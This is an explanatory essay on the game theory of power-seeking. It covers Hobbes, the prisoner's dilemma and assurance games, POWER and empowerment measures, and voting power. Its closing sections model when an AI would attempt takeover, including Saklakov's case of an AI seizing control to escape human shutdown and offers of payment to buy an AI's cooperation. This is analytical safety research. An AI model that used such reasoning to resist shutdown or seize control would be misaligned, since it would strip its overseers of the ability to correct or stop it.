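# When self-interested agents gain by controlling others: the game theory of seeking power

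## Self-interest, control and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can explain why an agent with no ill will towards anyone may still try to control the people, firms or states around it. A farmer keeps a harvest only if the neighbours leave it alone, and a small state survives only if larger ones let it. An agent that can decide what its neighbours do depends less on their goodwill. Control over others is the ability to change what other agents do or receive, whether or not they consent. Power, a broader notion, is an agent's ability to get what it wants despite what others do.

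Long before game theory existed, philosophers argued about when self-interested agents gain by controlling others. The best-known argument, by Thomas Hobbes, dates from 1651. Researchers now ask the same question about AI systems. The answer depends on a few terms whose everyday meanings are misleading, most of all "self-interest".

### Self-interest, malice and rationality

An agent is self-interested if its payoff depends only on what happens to it. It does not help or harm others as an end in itself, but it may do either, including great harm, if that is the easiest way to get something it wants.

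A malicious agent, by contrast, counts another's loss as a gain. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, a game-theoretic reading of Hobbes, wrote down a utility function that keeps such motives apart. Let an agent receive m₁ units of some resource and its counterpart m₂. The agent's utility is

u = m₁ − α·max(m₁ − m₂, 0) − |α|·max(m₂ − m₁, 0)

where α describes its attitude to relative standing. At α = 0 the last two terms vanish and the agent cares only about its own m₁, which is self-interest. A negative α describes what Schaefer and Sohn call a dominator, who enjoys being ahead. A positive α describes someone who dislikes any gap, in either direction.

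Suppose an agent can choose between 4 units for each side and 3 units for itself with nothing for the other. The self-interested agent takes the equal split because 4 is more than 3. A dominator with α = −1 values the equal split at 4 and the unequal one at 3 + 3 = 6, so it gives up a unit of its own to leave the other with nothing. This choice can be used as a test, because an agent that accepts a loss to make others worse off, with no later benefit to itself, is not self-interested. A model that assumes self-interest will mispredict what such an agent does.

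The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes an economically rational player as one that can rank outcomes, can work out which actions lead to which outcomes, and chooses the actions that lead to the outcomes it ranks highest, given what the other players do. Whether a player meets this standard does not depend on its goals, so a charity can be rational even if a thief is not. The standard does not require conscious thought either, since natural selection or market competition can produce an agent that behaves this way. Many theorists want the theory to cover a bear, a bee, a firm or a country as well as a person.

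### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

A payoff is a number that represents how highly an agent ranks an outcome. Sometimes only the order of the numbers matters, so payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same preferences as payoffs of 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. When an agent has to weigh risks, the sizes of the numbers matter too.

A strategy is a complete plan of action, and a best response is a strategy that gives an agent its highest payoff given the strategies the others choose. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which every agent is playing a best response, so no agent can do better by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can be bad for every agent in it, and a game can have several equilibria.

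In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to the same total whatever happens. If two agents divide 10 units of land, one can go from 5 to 7 only if the other drops to 3. (In a zero-sum game, that total is zero.) Control is often constant-sum, since two rivals cannot both command the same army. But their total payoff usually varies, because fighting destroys wealth and trade creates it. Analysts who confuse control with payoffs will miss that rivals for power can have reason to bargain, since both may lose heavily from the contest itself.

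Anarchy is a setting with no outside authority to enforce property rights or promises. It need not be chaotic. Governments deal with one another under anarchy every day, mostly without fighting.

### Hobbes's argument

In *Leviathan*, published after a decade of civil war in England, Hobbes set out to show what happens to people under anarchy. He argues in Chapter 11 that people want to secure their future satisfactions as well as enjoy their present ones, and so he attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power". The cause is not always greed. Even someone who would be content with moderate power seeks more, because without more he "cannot assure the power and means to live well" that he already has. Kings have the greatest power of all, yet they still work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

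The text gives conflicting evidence on whether this kind of insecurity makes the demand for power unlimited. In chapter 11, the desire for power ends only at death, but in chapter 13, a man masters others only until he sees no power left that could endanger him.

In Chapter 13, Hobbes argues that this motive leads to conflict. People are roughly equal, at least in that the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with allies, so they have equal hope of getting what they want. When two of them want a thing that only one can have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants, builds or owns good land must therefore expect others to join forces and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next invader. The reasonable defence is what Hobbes calls anticipation, which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, before they do the same. A minority enjoy conquest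 for its own sake and carry it further than safety requires. This forces even those who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" to expand, since people who only defend themselves do not last long.

Hobbes names competition, diffidence and glory as the causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, diffidence (which then meant distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". A self-interested agent can plainly have the first two motives. Glory looks more like a taste for superiority, but Schaefer and Sohn point out that a reputation for strength deters attackers and attracts allies, so even an agent without pride may still gain by avenging an insult.

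Hobbes defines war as the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, whether or not they are fighting. The losses begin before any battle, because nobody farms, builds or trades when others may take what they produce. Promises do not help, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Only a common power that all parties fear can make them keep their word.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy*, most scholars once read Hobbes as a psychological egoist, someone who holds that people only ever pursue their own good, but many now reject that reading. The argument about anticipation does not depend on which reading is right. It holds for self-interested agents, who are the easiest to model.

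### Two small games

Two neighbours live under anarchy. Each can seize what the other has or hold back, and must choose without knowing the other's choice. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

| | Other restrains | Other seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Seize** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other agent shows restraint, seizing yields 5 and restraint yields 3. If the other agent seizes, seizing yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Seizing strictly dominates restraint because it is better in both cases. Mutual seizure is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and each agent gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

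This is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, as seizing alone, mutual restraint, mutual seizure and restraining alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) relates that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation tried such a game on two colleagues in 1950, and that Albert Tucker later came up with the story about prisoners. The entry also describes an observation by the philosopher Philip Pettit that bears on control. Someone who shirks a contribution to a public good usually just enjoys the benefit without contributing, but a lone holdout from a general disarmament can subjugate everyone else and leave them worse off than if nobody had disarmed. Likewise, in the table, the victim of a lone seizure gets 0, which is less than the 1 each player gets when both seize.

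Talking beforehand changes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. If one neighbour believes the other's promise to hold back, seizing pays 5. Moving in turn does not help either, because an agent that sees the other restrain still prefers 5 to 3. (Playing the game repeatedly can help, but that requires a model with time in it.)

Now change one number. Suppose a conquered neighbour works badly, so that seizing from someone who restrains is worth only 2.

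| | Other restrains | Other seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Seize** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The best response to restraint is now restraint, which yields 3 rather than 2, and the best response to seizure is still seizure, which yields 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual seizure are therefore both equilibria. (If the agents can randomise, there is a third, in which each restrains exactly half the time.) Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt. An agent's choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to the other restraining. Restraint yields 3q on average and seizure yields 2q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + q, so the agent does better to restrain if q is above ½ and to seize if q is below ½. At q = 0.6, for example, restraint yields 1.8 and seizure yields 1.6.

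In the prisoner's dilemma, agents seize out of greed, since each would do so even if it were certain that the other was harmless. In the assurance game, an agent seizes out of fear, and only if it thinks the other is more likely to seize than not. Two differences in payoffs are enough to tell which motives are present. The payoff from seizing alone minus the payoff from mutual restraint measures greed, and is 5 − 3 = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 − 3 = −1 in the assurance game. The payoff from mutual seizure minus the payoff from being the only one to show restraint measures fear, and is 1 in both games.

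It matters which game the agents are playing because the remedies differ. In the assurance game, one agent can solve the problem by moving first and visibly holding back, since the other then gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by seizing. Hobbes's remedy, a power that punishes seizure, works in both games. To make restraint the better choice whatever the other agent does, the fine must exceed 2 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 1 in the assurance game.

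### How much fear it takes

The threshold of one half depends on the payoffs chosen. In any assurance game the threshold is F / (F + L), where F is the fear term and L is what an agent loses by seizing from someone who would have restrained. With F = 1 and L = 1, the threshold is ½. *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler 2009) uses payoffs of 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone, 0 for mutual defection and −2 for cooperating alone, so F = 2, L = 1 and the threshold is ⅔. If restraining alone means death or enslavement, with a payoff of, say, −8 in the table above, F rises to 9 and an agent needs to be 90% sure that the other will restrain before it does so itself.

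A small doubt about another person's intentions makes it rational to strike first only if being struck first would be catastrophic. Hobbes's story is often told without this condition. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two people who might help each other build houses end up trying to kill each other first, and a small doubt is enough to start them off. But if striking first is worthwhile only when the other person is more than 50% likely to attack, a small doubt gives neither of them a reason to strike.

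Philosophers disagree about which game Hobbes was describing. John Rawls and David Gauthier chose the prisoner's dilemma, while Moehler argues for the assurance game. Schaefer and Sohn object that the prisoner's dilemma excludes people who would be content within modest bounds, and also excludes fear, since everyone seizes what they can regardless of what they believe others will do. They also object that the assurance game doesn't prove that war will follow, because peace is an equilibrium too.

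A mix of the two games is closer to the text. Suppose most agents have the assurance payoffs, with −8 for restraining alone, some greedy agents have the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and nobody can tell which is which. Once more than a tenth of the population is greedy, the rest cannot be 90% sure that anyone they meet will show restraint, so they seize too. Schaefer and Sohn get a stronger result by letting α vary by degrees. Their agents play for material payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and nobody with an α below ⅓ ever cooperates. If α is spread evenly from ⅓ to 1, universal cooperation is an equilibrium. Adding 1% of people just below ⅓ unravels it, even if nobody enjoys domination. The wariest cooperators then defect too, which raises the share of defectors to 2%, then 3%, and so on until everyone defects.

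However, the collapse depends on how the types are distributed. If α is spread evenly up to 2 instead of 1, the same 1% of defectors raises the total share of defectors to about 1.7%, where it stops. Whether a few untrustworthy agents ruin cooperation for everybody is therefore an empirical question about the population, which Hobbes's premises alone do not settle.

### The order of the analysis

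Both small games assume most of what an analyst would want to know, including the payoff of 5 or 2 for seizing. To derive such payoffs, the analyst first has to choose a measure of power, then ask how much of it a single agent would want and whether that demand has a limit. The next step is to solve for the equilibrium between two rivals who each choose how much to put into fighting, instead of just whether to seize. The analysis then has to include time, since a rival that wins today may be stronger tomorrow. A third agent makes alliances possible, so games with a few rivals need separate treatment from games with many, where no single agent may matter much. The last step is to test the predictions against simulated and learning agents, which do not always reach the equilibrium derived algebraically.

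## Choosing a measure of power

A state that conquers its neighbour may want the neighbour's coal, or it may want to be better placed for whatever it needs later. Only the second motive is power-seeking, and an observer cannot tell the two apart from the conquest alone. To call an action power-seeking, an analyst needs to measure the agent's power after that action and after each alternative. The measure has to cover more than the agent's actual goal, because if power meant only the ability to achieve that goal, every sensible action would count as power-seeking.

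Counting possessions is not enough, because what soldiers, money or votes can achieve depends on the rules and on what others do.

### POWER for a single agent

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The paper models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities with which each action leads to other states. A goal is a reward function R that assigns a number to each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the next period's reward counts compared with this period's.

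For any goal R, let V(s) be the highest total of discounted rewards that the agent could collect if it started in state s and acted perfectly. POWER is the average of this best total over a range of goals, with two adjustments:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per period, so POWER lies between 0 and 1 if rewards do.

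Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets that state's reward, which is ½ on average. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one and gets ⅔ on average, or ¾ with three states. Options that the agent can use only briefly add less. An agent that can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must return immediately after each visit, has a POWER of about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

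An action seeks POWER, compared with another action, if it leads on average to states with higher POWER. Whether agents tend to choose such actions doesn't follow from this definition, and Turner and colleagues prove several theorems on the question. In one of their examples, a route with a POWER of ¾ is the best choice for only a third of goals, because it is usually a detour, and a route with a POWER of ⅔ is best for the rest.

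POWER depends on which goals the analyst averages over. If the only goal considered is to be switched off, being switched off has the highest possible POWER. A more cautious approach counts one option as giving more power than another only if it makes achievable everything the other does, and more. This needs no assumption about which goals are likely, but it leaves many options unranked. For example, if one road leads to A or B and another to C, D or E, neither road offers everything the other does. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves that no measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. He adds that such measures are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power.

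POWER also assumes perfect play. In a lottery, some choice of ticket would win the jackpot, so a perfect player counts as able to win it, but a buyer who cannot tell which ticket will win has no such power in the ordinary sense. Turner and colleagues give this example and define a second version to address it, which replaces the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. They illustrate it with five final states, two of which can be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomical number. With rewards drawn evenly from 0 to 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of ½. This rises to ¾ once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and to ⅚ if it also finds the other two. An agent can therefore gain power by learning, even if its surroundings stay the same.

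### POWER among several agents

A Markov decision process can represent other agents only as part of the environment. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Stavrianos's post about a project supervised by Turner, extends the measure to several agents. The post gives the example of a team project, in which how well one member can do, whatever that member wants from the project, depends on whether the colleagues follow instructions, sabotage the work or pursue their own aims. Turner first considered measuring what an agent could achieve even if everyone else did their best to stop it, but decided instead to measure what the agent could achieve given what the others actually do.

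The setting is a Bayesian game. Each agent privately learns its type, which fixes its goal, and then all of them act at the same time. A strategy σᵢ tells agent i what to do for each type it might turn out to be, and may involve chance. Write fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for the payoff that agent i expects if its type is tᵢ, it takes action aᵢ, and the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = average over tᵢ of [ the maximum over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

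In words, this is the best payoff the agent could get, averaged over its possible goals, with the others' strategies held fixed.

The agent's own strategy does not appear on the right-hand side, so in a game with a single simultaneous move, no agent can raise its own POWER. Take the assurance game between two neighbours, in which the best response to restraint yields 3 and the best response to seizure yields 1. An agent therefore has a POWER of 3 if its neighbour shows restraint and 1 if its neighbour seizes. A neighbour that switches to seizing lowers the agent's POWER by 2 but does not raise its own, which depends only on what the agent does. The model can describe conquest as a gain in power only if it includes a later stage in which the conquest has changed what others can or will do. Stavrianos left that extension to future work.

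### The constant-sum theorem

Stavrianos and Turner's main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always total c, the agents' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum is exactly c if and only if their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts from the fact that, for any type, an agent's best action gives at least as high a payoff as the action, or mixture of actions, that its strategy prescribes. Averaged over types, this means each agent's POWER is at least its expected payoff. Payoffs sum to c in every outcome, so expected payoffs also sum to c, and total POWER is at least c. The two totals are equal only if no agent's POWER exceeds its expected payoff. That happens when every agent is playing a best response for each type it might have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

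Matching pennies illustrates the theorem. Two players each show heads or tails. The first, the matcher, wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. Each player has only one possible goal, so no averaging over goals is needed, and c is 0.

| Strategies | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both randomise evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Matcher always shows heads, opponent randomises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
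| Both always show heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Against a player who randomises evenly, heads and tails both have an average payoff of 0, so that is the best available. If the matcher always shows heads, the opponent could win 1 every time by showing tails, whether or not he does so. If both always show heads, the matcher already wins 1 each time and the opponent could win 1 by switching to tails, so both have the power to win even though they can't both win the same round.

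The sum exceeds c by the total that the players fail to collect. In the last row, the matcher collects everything she could, while the opponent gets −1 when he could have had 1, so the excess is 2.

Better play makes POWER scarcer, if "better" means harder to exploit. A player's strategy has no effect on her own POWER, but it determines what her opponents could win from her. If the matcher in the second row starts to randomise, her POWER stays at 0 and her opponent's falls from 1 to 0. Suppose instead that her opponent notices she always shows heads and switches to always showing tails. His payoff rises from 0 to 1, but he is now predictable too, so her POWER rises to 1 and the sum rises to 2. POWER becomes scarce as the players approach equilibrium, and a player who improves his own payoff can move them further away from it.

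Stavrianos draws the broader lesson that as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them, one agent's gain in POWER increasingly requires another's loss. This would explain why agents might not fight over resources until they are fairly capable. One reader objected in the comments that the theorem only formalizes the obvious point that playing a constant-sum game better makes it harder for the others to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did, and had not believed the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He also saw value in proving the intuitive conclusion with a measure that mirrors the single-agent one. The reader then admitted missing the point about unused opportunities, and liked the result somewhat more. The objection is fair about the direction of the effect, but the theorem adds the exact condition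 under which a gain for one agent must be a loss for another.

The condition does not carry over to games where the total payoff varies. In the assurance game, POWER sums to 6 when both neighbours restrain and to 2 when both seize, and both outcomes are equilibria. Even agents with identical payoffs can each have less POWER than they could in the best case, contrary to what Stavrianos suspected. Suppose two allies each get 3 if both adopt one plan, 1 if both adopt another, and 0 if they choose differently. If both have settled on the worse plan, each has a POWER of 1, although their interests do not conflict.

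### Power from committing first

A measure of power that holds the others' strategies fixed misses an old way to control people. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Suppose each gets 2 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the one who goes straight gets 3. In the equilibrium where each swerves half the time, each has a POWER of 1.5.

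Now suppose one driver visibly tears off his steering wheel. If the other driver's strategy is held fixed, going straight still gets him 1.5, so his POWER is unchanged. It could not have risen, because removing an option never increases a maximum. But the other driver can now get 1 by swerving and 0 by going straight, so she swerves, and he gets 3. Turner raises this example in the comments and sets it aside as out of scope. To capture this kind of power, an analyst has to work out how others will respond to the commitment before calculating POWER, which here is 3 for the driver without a steering wheel and 1 for the other driver.

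### Empowerment

POWER requires a list of possible goals. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, does without one. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Polani, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register at a later time. Channel capacity is a term from information theory for the most information, in bits, that an input can pass on to an output. With A for the agent's actions over n steps and Sₙ for the state that follows, empowerment is

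E(s) = the maximum, over all ways of choosing A, of I(A; Sₙ)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the later state. In a world without chance, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) shows, this is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A prisoner who can reach two states has 1 bit of empowerment, and one with a key who can reach eight has 3 bits. Noise lowers the figure. A lever that sets a gate open or shut as intended nine times out of ten gives about 0.53 bits, and a lever that works only half the time gives none.

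The driver without a steering wheel has only one action left, so he has no empowerment over the race, even though he is about to win it. Empowerment therefore doesn't measure the power that comes from commitment either, and in this case it falls as the driver's power rises.

Turner and colleagues also object that the analyst must choose the number of steps n, and in one of their examples empowerment jumps back and forth depending on whether n is odd or even. Their other objection is that the usual definition considers only the final state, so it can give two situations the same score even if the agent can control what happens along the way in only one of them. They acknowledge that measuring influence over the whole sequence of states would fix the second problem.

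Measuring influence over whole sequences would still not take goals into account. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures influence this way and gives an example in which the measure favours the wrong choice. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which of the person's controls work. If the robot enables a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, the person has eight choices at each step, counting the choice to do nothing, and an empowerment of 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the robot instead enables the controls that lead to the goals, empowerment is only about 3.7 bits. Yet the person can achieve any of the four goals with certainty in the second case, and none of them in the first.

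This case was built to make the point, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 50,000 random situations without such traps. They ranked these once by empowerment and once by a measure based on the person's chance of attaining each goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

The goal-based measure also differs from POWER. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes axioms for such measures, including one that adding a goal the person cannot reach should leave power unchanged. POWER violates this axiom because it is an average over goals. An agent that is sure to achieve either of two goals, each worth 1, has an average of 1. Adding two unreachable goals cuts that average to ½. Comparisons of POWER are therefore reliable only when the list of goals stays the same.

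### When helping one person disempowers another

Some researchers have proposed that AI assistants should maximise their user's empowerment, because an assistant could then help without having to guess what the user wants. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a bystander. They placed a user, a bystander and an assistant in gridworlds, which are simulated grids, here of 5 by 5 squares, with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards goal squares, and boxes can block their way. The assistant learned by trial and error to serve the user, and its training did not take the bystander's empowerment into account.

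Yang and colleagues measure a person's empowerment as the mutual information between that person's actions and the state three steps later. They calculate it from how everyone actually behaves, omitting the maximisation in the standard definition. An assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and compared an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and pursues it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

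| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants harmed the bystander by pushing boxes towards its goal and then standing on the goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so whenever it moved near the user. None of them had anything to gain from the bystander's loss itself. This matches the definition of self-interest used in this analysis, with the user's interest in place of the assistant's own.

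Assistants that maximised empowerment disempowered bystanders less often once they could move any box, possibly because they had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way. The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the two most capable kinds of assistant. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, while the empowerment calculation already assumes a bystander who moves at random.

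They also prove a general condition under which the bystander ends up worse off. Call an assistant's action a trade-off if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's. The bystander ends up worse off if the assistant chooses trade-offs often enough, compared with the random assistant, that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains from the assistant's other actions, so the mere existence of trade-offs is not enough.

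However, empowerment is not constant-sum in these worlds. In 106 layouts where the usual assistant disempowered the bystander, Yang and colleagues trained another assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the layouts and had no significant change in the rest, but the user collected less reward. The bystanders in all these experiments followed fixed rules and never fought back, so the results show how one agent's power can fall as a side effect of another's gain, but not what happens between rivals.

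### Voting power

In a committee, control over others is easy to quantify. In 1946, Lionel Penrose proposed measuring a voter's power by assuming that everyone else votes yes or no by the toss of a coin, then finding the probability that the voter is decisive, meaning that changing their vote would change the result. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2003) explains this measure and its main rival.

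*Voting power*, an online article about the US Electoral College, gives an example of three states with 49, 49 and 2 votes, where 51 votes are needed to win. Any two states can win together and none can win alone. Each state is therefore decisive exactly when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote. This gives every state, including the one with 2 votes, a Penrose power of ½. Dividing each voter's power by the total gives the Banzhaf index, which is ⅓ for each state. A voter can also have no power at all. From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. The other members had four or two votes each and a decision needed twelve, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome.

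The rival measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, treats power as a share of a prize that the winners divide. If voters join a coalition one by one, a voter's index is the share of all possible orders in which that voter brings the coalition up to the required number of votes. In the three-state example, each state does so in two of the six orders, so the index is again ⅓. If the rule changes so that all three states must agree, each still expects a third of the prize, but its Penrose power drops from ½ to ¼ because its vote is decisive only if both of the others vote yes. The Shapley–Shubik index suits a fight over a prize, while Penrose's measure is the better choice for a decision that affects everyone, such as whether to go to war.

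Both measures describe only the voting rule. They leave out what the voters want, how well they persuade or threaten one another, and whether one of them can force the others to give way by committing first. Felsenthal and Machover defend this as a deliberate choice and compare it to equality before the law, which does not guarantee equal results. They also warn against adding up the Penrose power of several voters, because the measure assumes that voters act independently. Under the 1958 rule, the separate powers of France, Germany and Belgium added up to 0.8125, but a bloc of the three that always voted together would have had a power of only 0.75.

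Penrose's measure can also be used to put a price on control over another agent. Suppose, as Felsenthal and Machover do, that an outsider will gain £1 million if a bill passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and knows nothing about how the members will vote. Control of one member's vote is worth that member's Penrose power times £1 million. With three members and majority rule, that is £500,000. A second vote is worth another £500,000 because two votes guarantee the result. A third is worth nothing, so a self-interested outsider would not pay for it. If the bill needs unanimity, the value doubles with each vote, from £250,000 for the first to £500,000 for the second and £1 million for the third.

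## Testing whether one agent's demand for power has a limit

The outsider who wanted a bill passed needed only two votes out of three, so their demand for power was limited. Few agents reach a point where more power would be useless. Most stop earlier, because the next gain isn't worth what they would give up for it or because pursuing it would risk what they already have.

To find that stopping point, an analyst can start by holding the rivals' strength and behavior fixed while one agent decides whether to seek more power. Rivals who respond will change the agent's chance of success, but the test below works for any chance of success.

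### The threshold for a bid for dominance

Suppose an agent can live in peace with what it has, or make a bid for dominance that either succeeds completely or fails completely. Let P be the value of peace to the agent, V the value of victory, D the value of defeat, and p the chance of success. The bid is worth pV + (1 − p)D on average, which is more than P when

p > (P − D) / (V − D)

The right-hand side is the threshold, which measures how far up the scale from defeat to victory the agent already is. If peace is halfway up, the bid needs a better than even chance of success. If peace is barely better than defeat, almost any chance is enough.

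Suppose an agent has 10% of all resources in peace, gets everything if it fights and wins, and keeps nothing if it loses. Its threshold, the chance of winning above which it prefers to fight, depends on how value rises with its share of resources, x. If value is proportional to x, peace is worth 0.1, victory 1 and defeat 0, so the threshold is 10%. If value is √x, peace is worth 0.316 and victory is still worth 1, so the threshold is 32%. If value is x/(x + 0.01), which levels off early, peace is worth 0.909 and victory 0.990, so the threshold is 92%.

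War can destroy part of the prize, which lowers V. The agent can also lose other things, such as lives or effort, whether it wins or not. If these other losses total c, the condition becomes p > (P − D + c) / (V − D).

| Value of a share x | No cost | War destroys half the prize | Fighting costs 0.05 in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| √x | 32% | 45% | 37% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | 92% | 93% | 97% |

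Destruction hardly matters to the agent in the last row, because it values half the world nearly as much as the whole, but a direct cost matters a great deal. Even certain victory is not worth having once c exceeds V − P, which is only 0.081 for this agent, compared with 0.9 for the agent in the first row.

The threshold also rises as an agent grows, since it has more to lose. An agent with proportional payoffs needs a 50% chance of success if it holds half of everything, and a 90% chance if it holds nine tenths. But a larger agent is usually more likely to win, so growth can make it more or less willing to fight. If an agent's chance of winning always equals its share and there are no costs, the proportional agent is indifferent at every size and the other two never bid.

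### Payoffs that never level off

An agent's demand for power can be unlimited because its payoff never levels off as it gains power, because only dominance would make it secure, or because its payoff depends on its rank. These causes can occur together, but they call for different remedies.

Payoffs that never level off are the simplest case. Suppose the same three agents can acquire resources peacefully by giving up 0.008 in value for each 1% of the total. The proportional agent gains 0.01 from each 1%, however much it already has, so it acquires everything. The √x agent stops at 39%, where the next 1% would add less value than it gives up. The third agent stops at about 10%. All three would accept more power if they had to give up nothing for it, so asking whether an agent wants more does not distinguish them. It is more useful to ask how much each agent would give up or risk to get more.

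Salamon's talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on joint work with Carl Shulman, illustrates the same contrast with an AI whose only goal is to make copies of a certain genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough to reach n. If n is as large as the universe can hold, the gamble yields 100 billion times as many copies on average, and the AI takes it. If n is far more than the universe can hold, the AI may become cautious again. Its choices would then depend on the tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. Its ability to run physics experiments doesn't grow in proportion to its share of the universe, so a modest share may serve it nearly as well as the whole.

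Rearranging the threshold formula gives the smallest share of all resources at which an agent prefers peace. If each agent has an even chance of winning everything, that share is half for the proportional agent, a quarter for the √x agent, and about 1% for the third agent.

An offer of peace must also be credible. If the agent thinks it will receive the promised share only with probability r, and otherwise ends up as badly off as if it had lost, its threshold is multiplied by r. No promise can then deter an agent that thinks it is more likely to win than to get what it was promised. Salamon likewise says that a bargain is possible only while the AI's chance of escape is below the chance that humans keep their word.

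Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) gives an example of an AI that values wealth w, in dollars, at 1 − e^(−0.01w), which levels off within a few hundred dollars. The AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it tries, and a 51% chance of receiving a promised payment if it cooperates. A payment of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, and about $70 would be enough if it were certain of being paid.

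Tests with small sums can mislead an analyst about whether an agent's payoffs level off. Forethought also considers an AI whose payoffs level off 10,000 times more slowly. It is almost indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing, so over such sums it looks like an agent with proportional payoffs. Yet $3.94 million would buy its cooperation in the same takeover case. To learn whether demand has a limit, an analyst needs evidence about choices with stakes as large as the prize.

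A low limit does not guarantee good behaviour either, because an AI with almost no interest in ruling the universe may still steal small sums. If its payoffs level off even faster than in the first example, it might choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of $394.

### Insecurity that only dominance removes

An agent that would be content with what it has may still seek dominance if it cannot count on keeping it. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, presents a model that isolates this motive. An AI earns a reward r in every period in which it runs. Humans shut it down with probability h in each period, unless it takes control, which removes the risk for good. Taking control costs the AI that period's reward and a one-off amount C. With a discount factor γ, the two courses are worth

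cooperation: r / (1 − γ(1 − h))

takeover: γr / (1 − γ) − C

At γ = 0.99 and h = 1%, cooperation is worth about 50r and takeover 99r − C. The AI therefore takes over if the cost C is less than about 49 periods' reward. Takeover leaves its reward per period unchanged, so its only gain is safety.

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. If takeover can fail, failure leaves the AI with nothing, and C is zero, the threshold is the value of cooperation divided by 99r.

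| Chance of shutdown in each period | Chance of success the AI needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |

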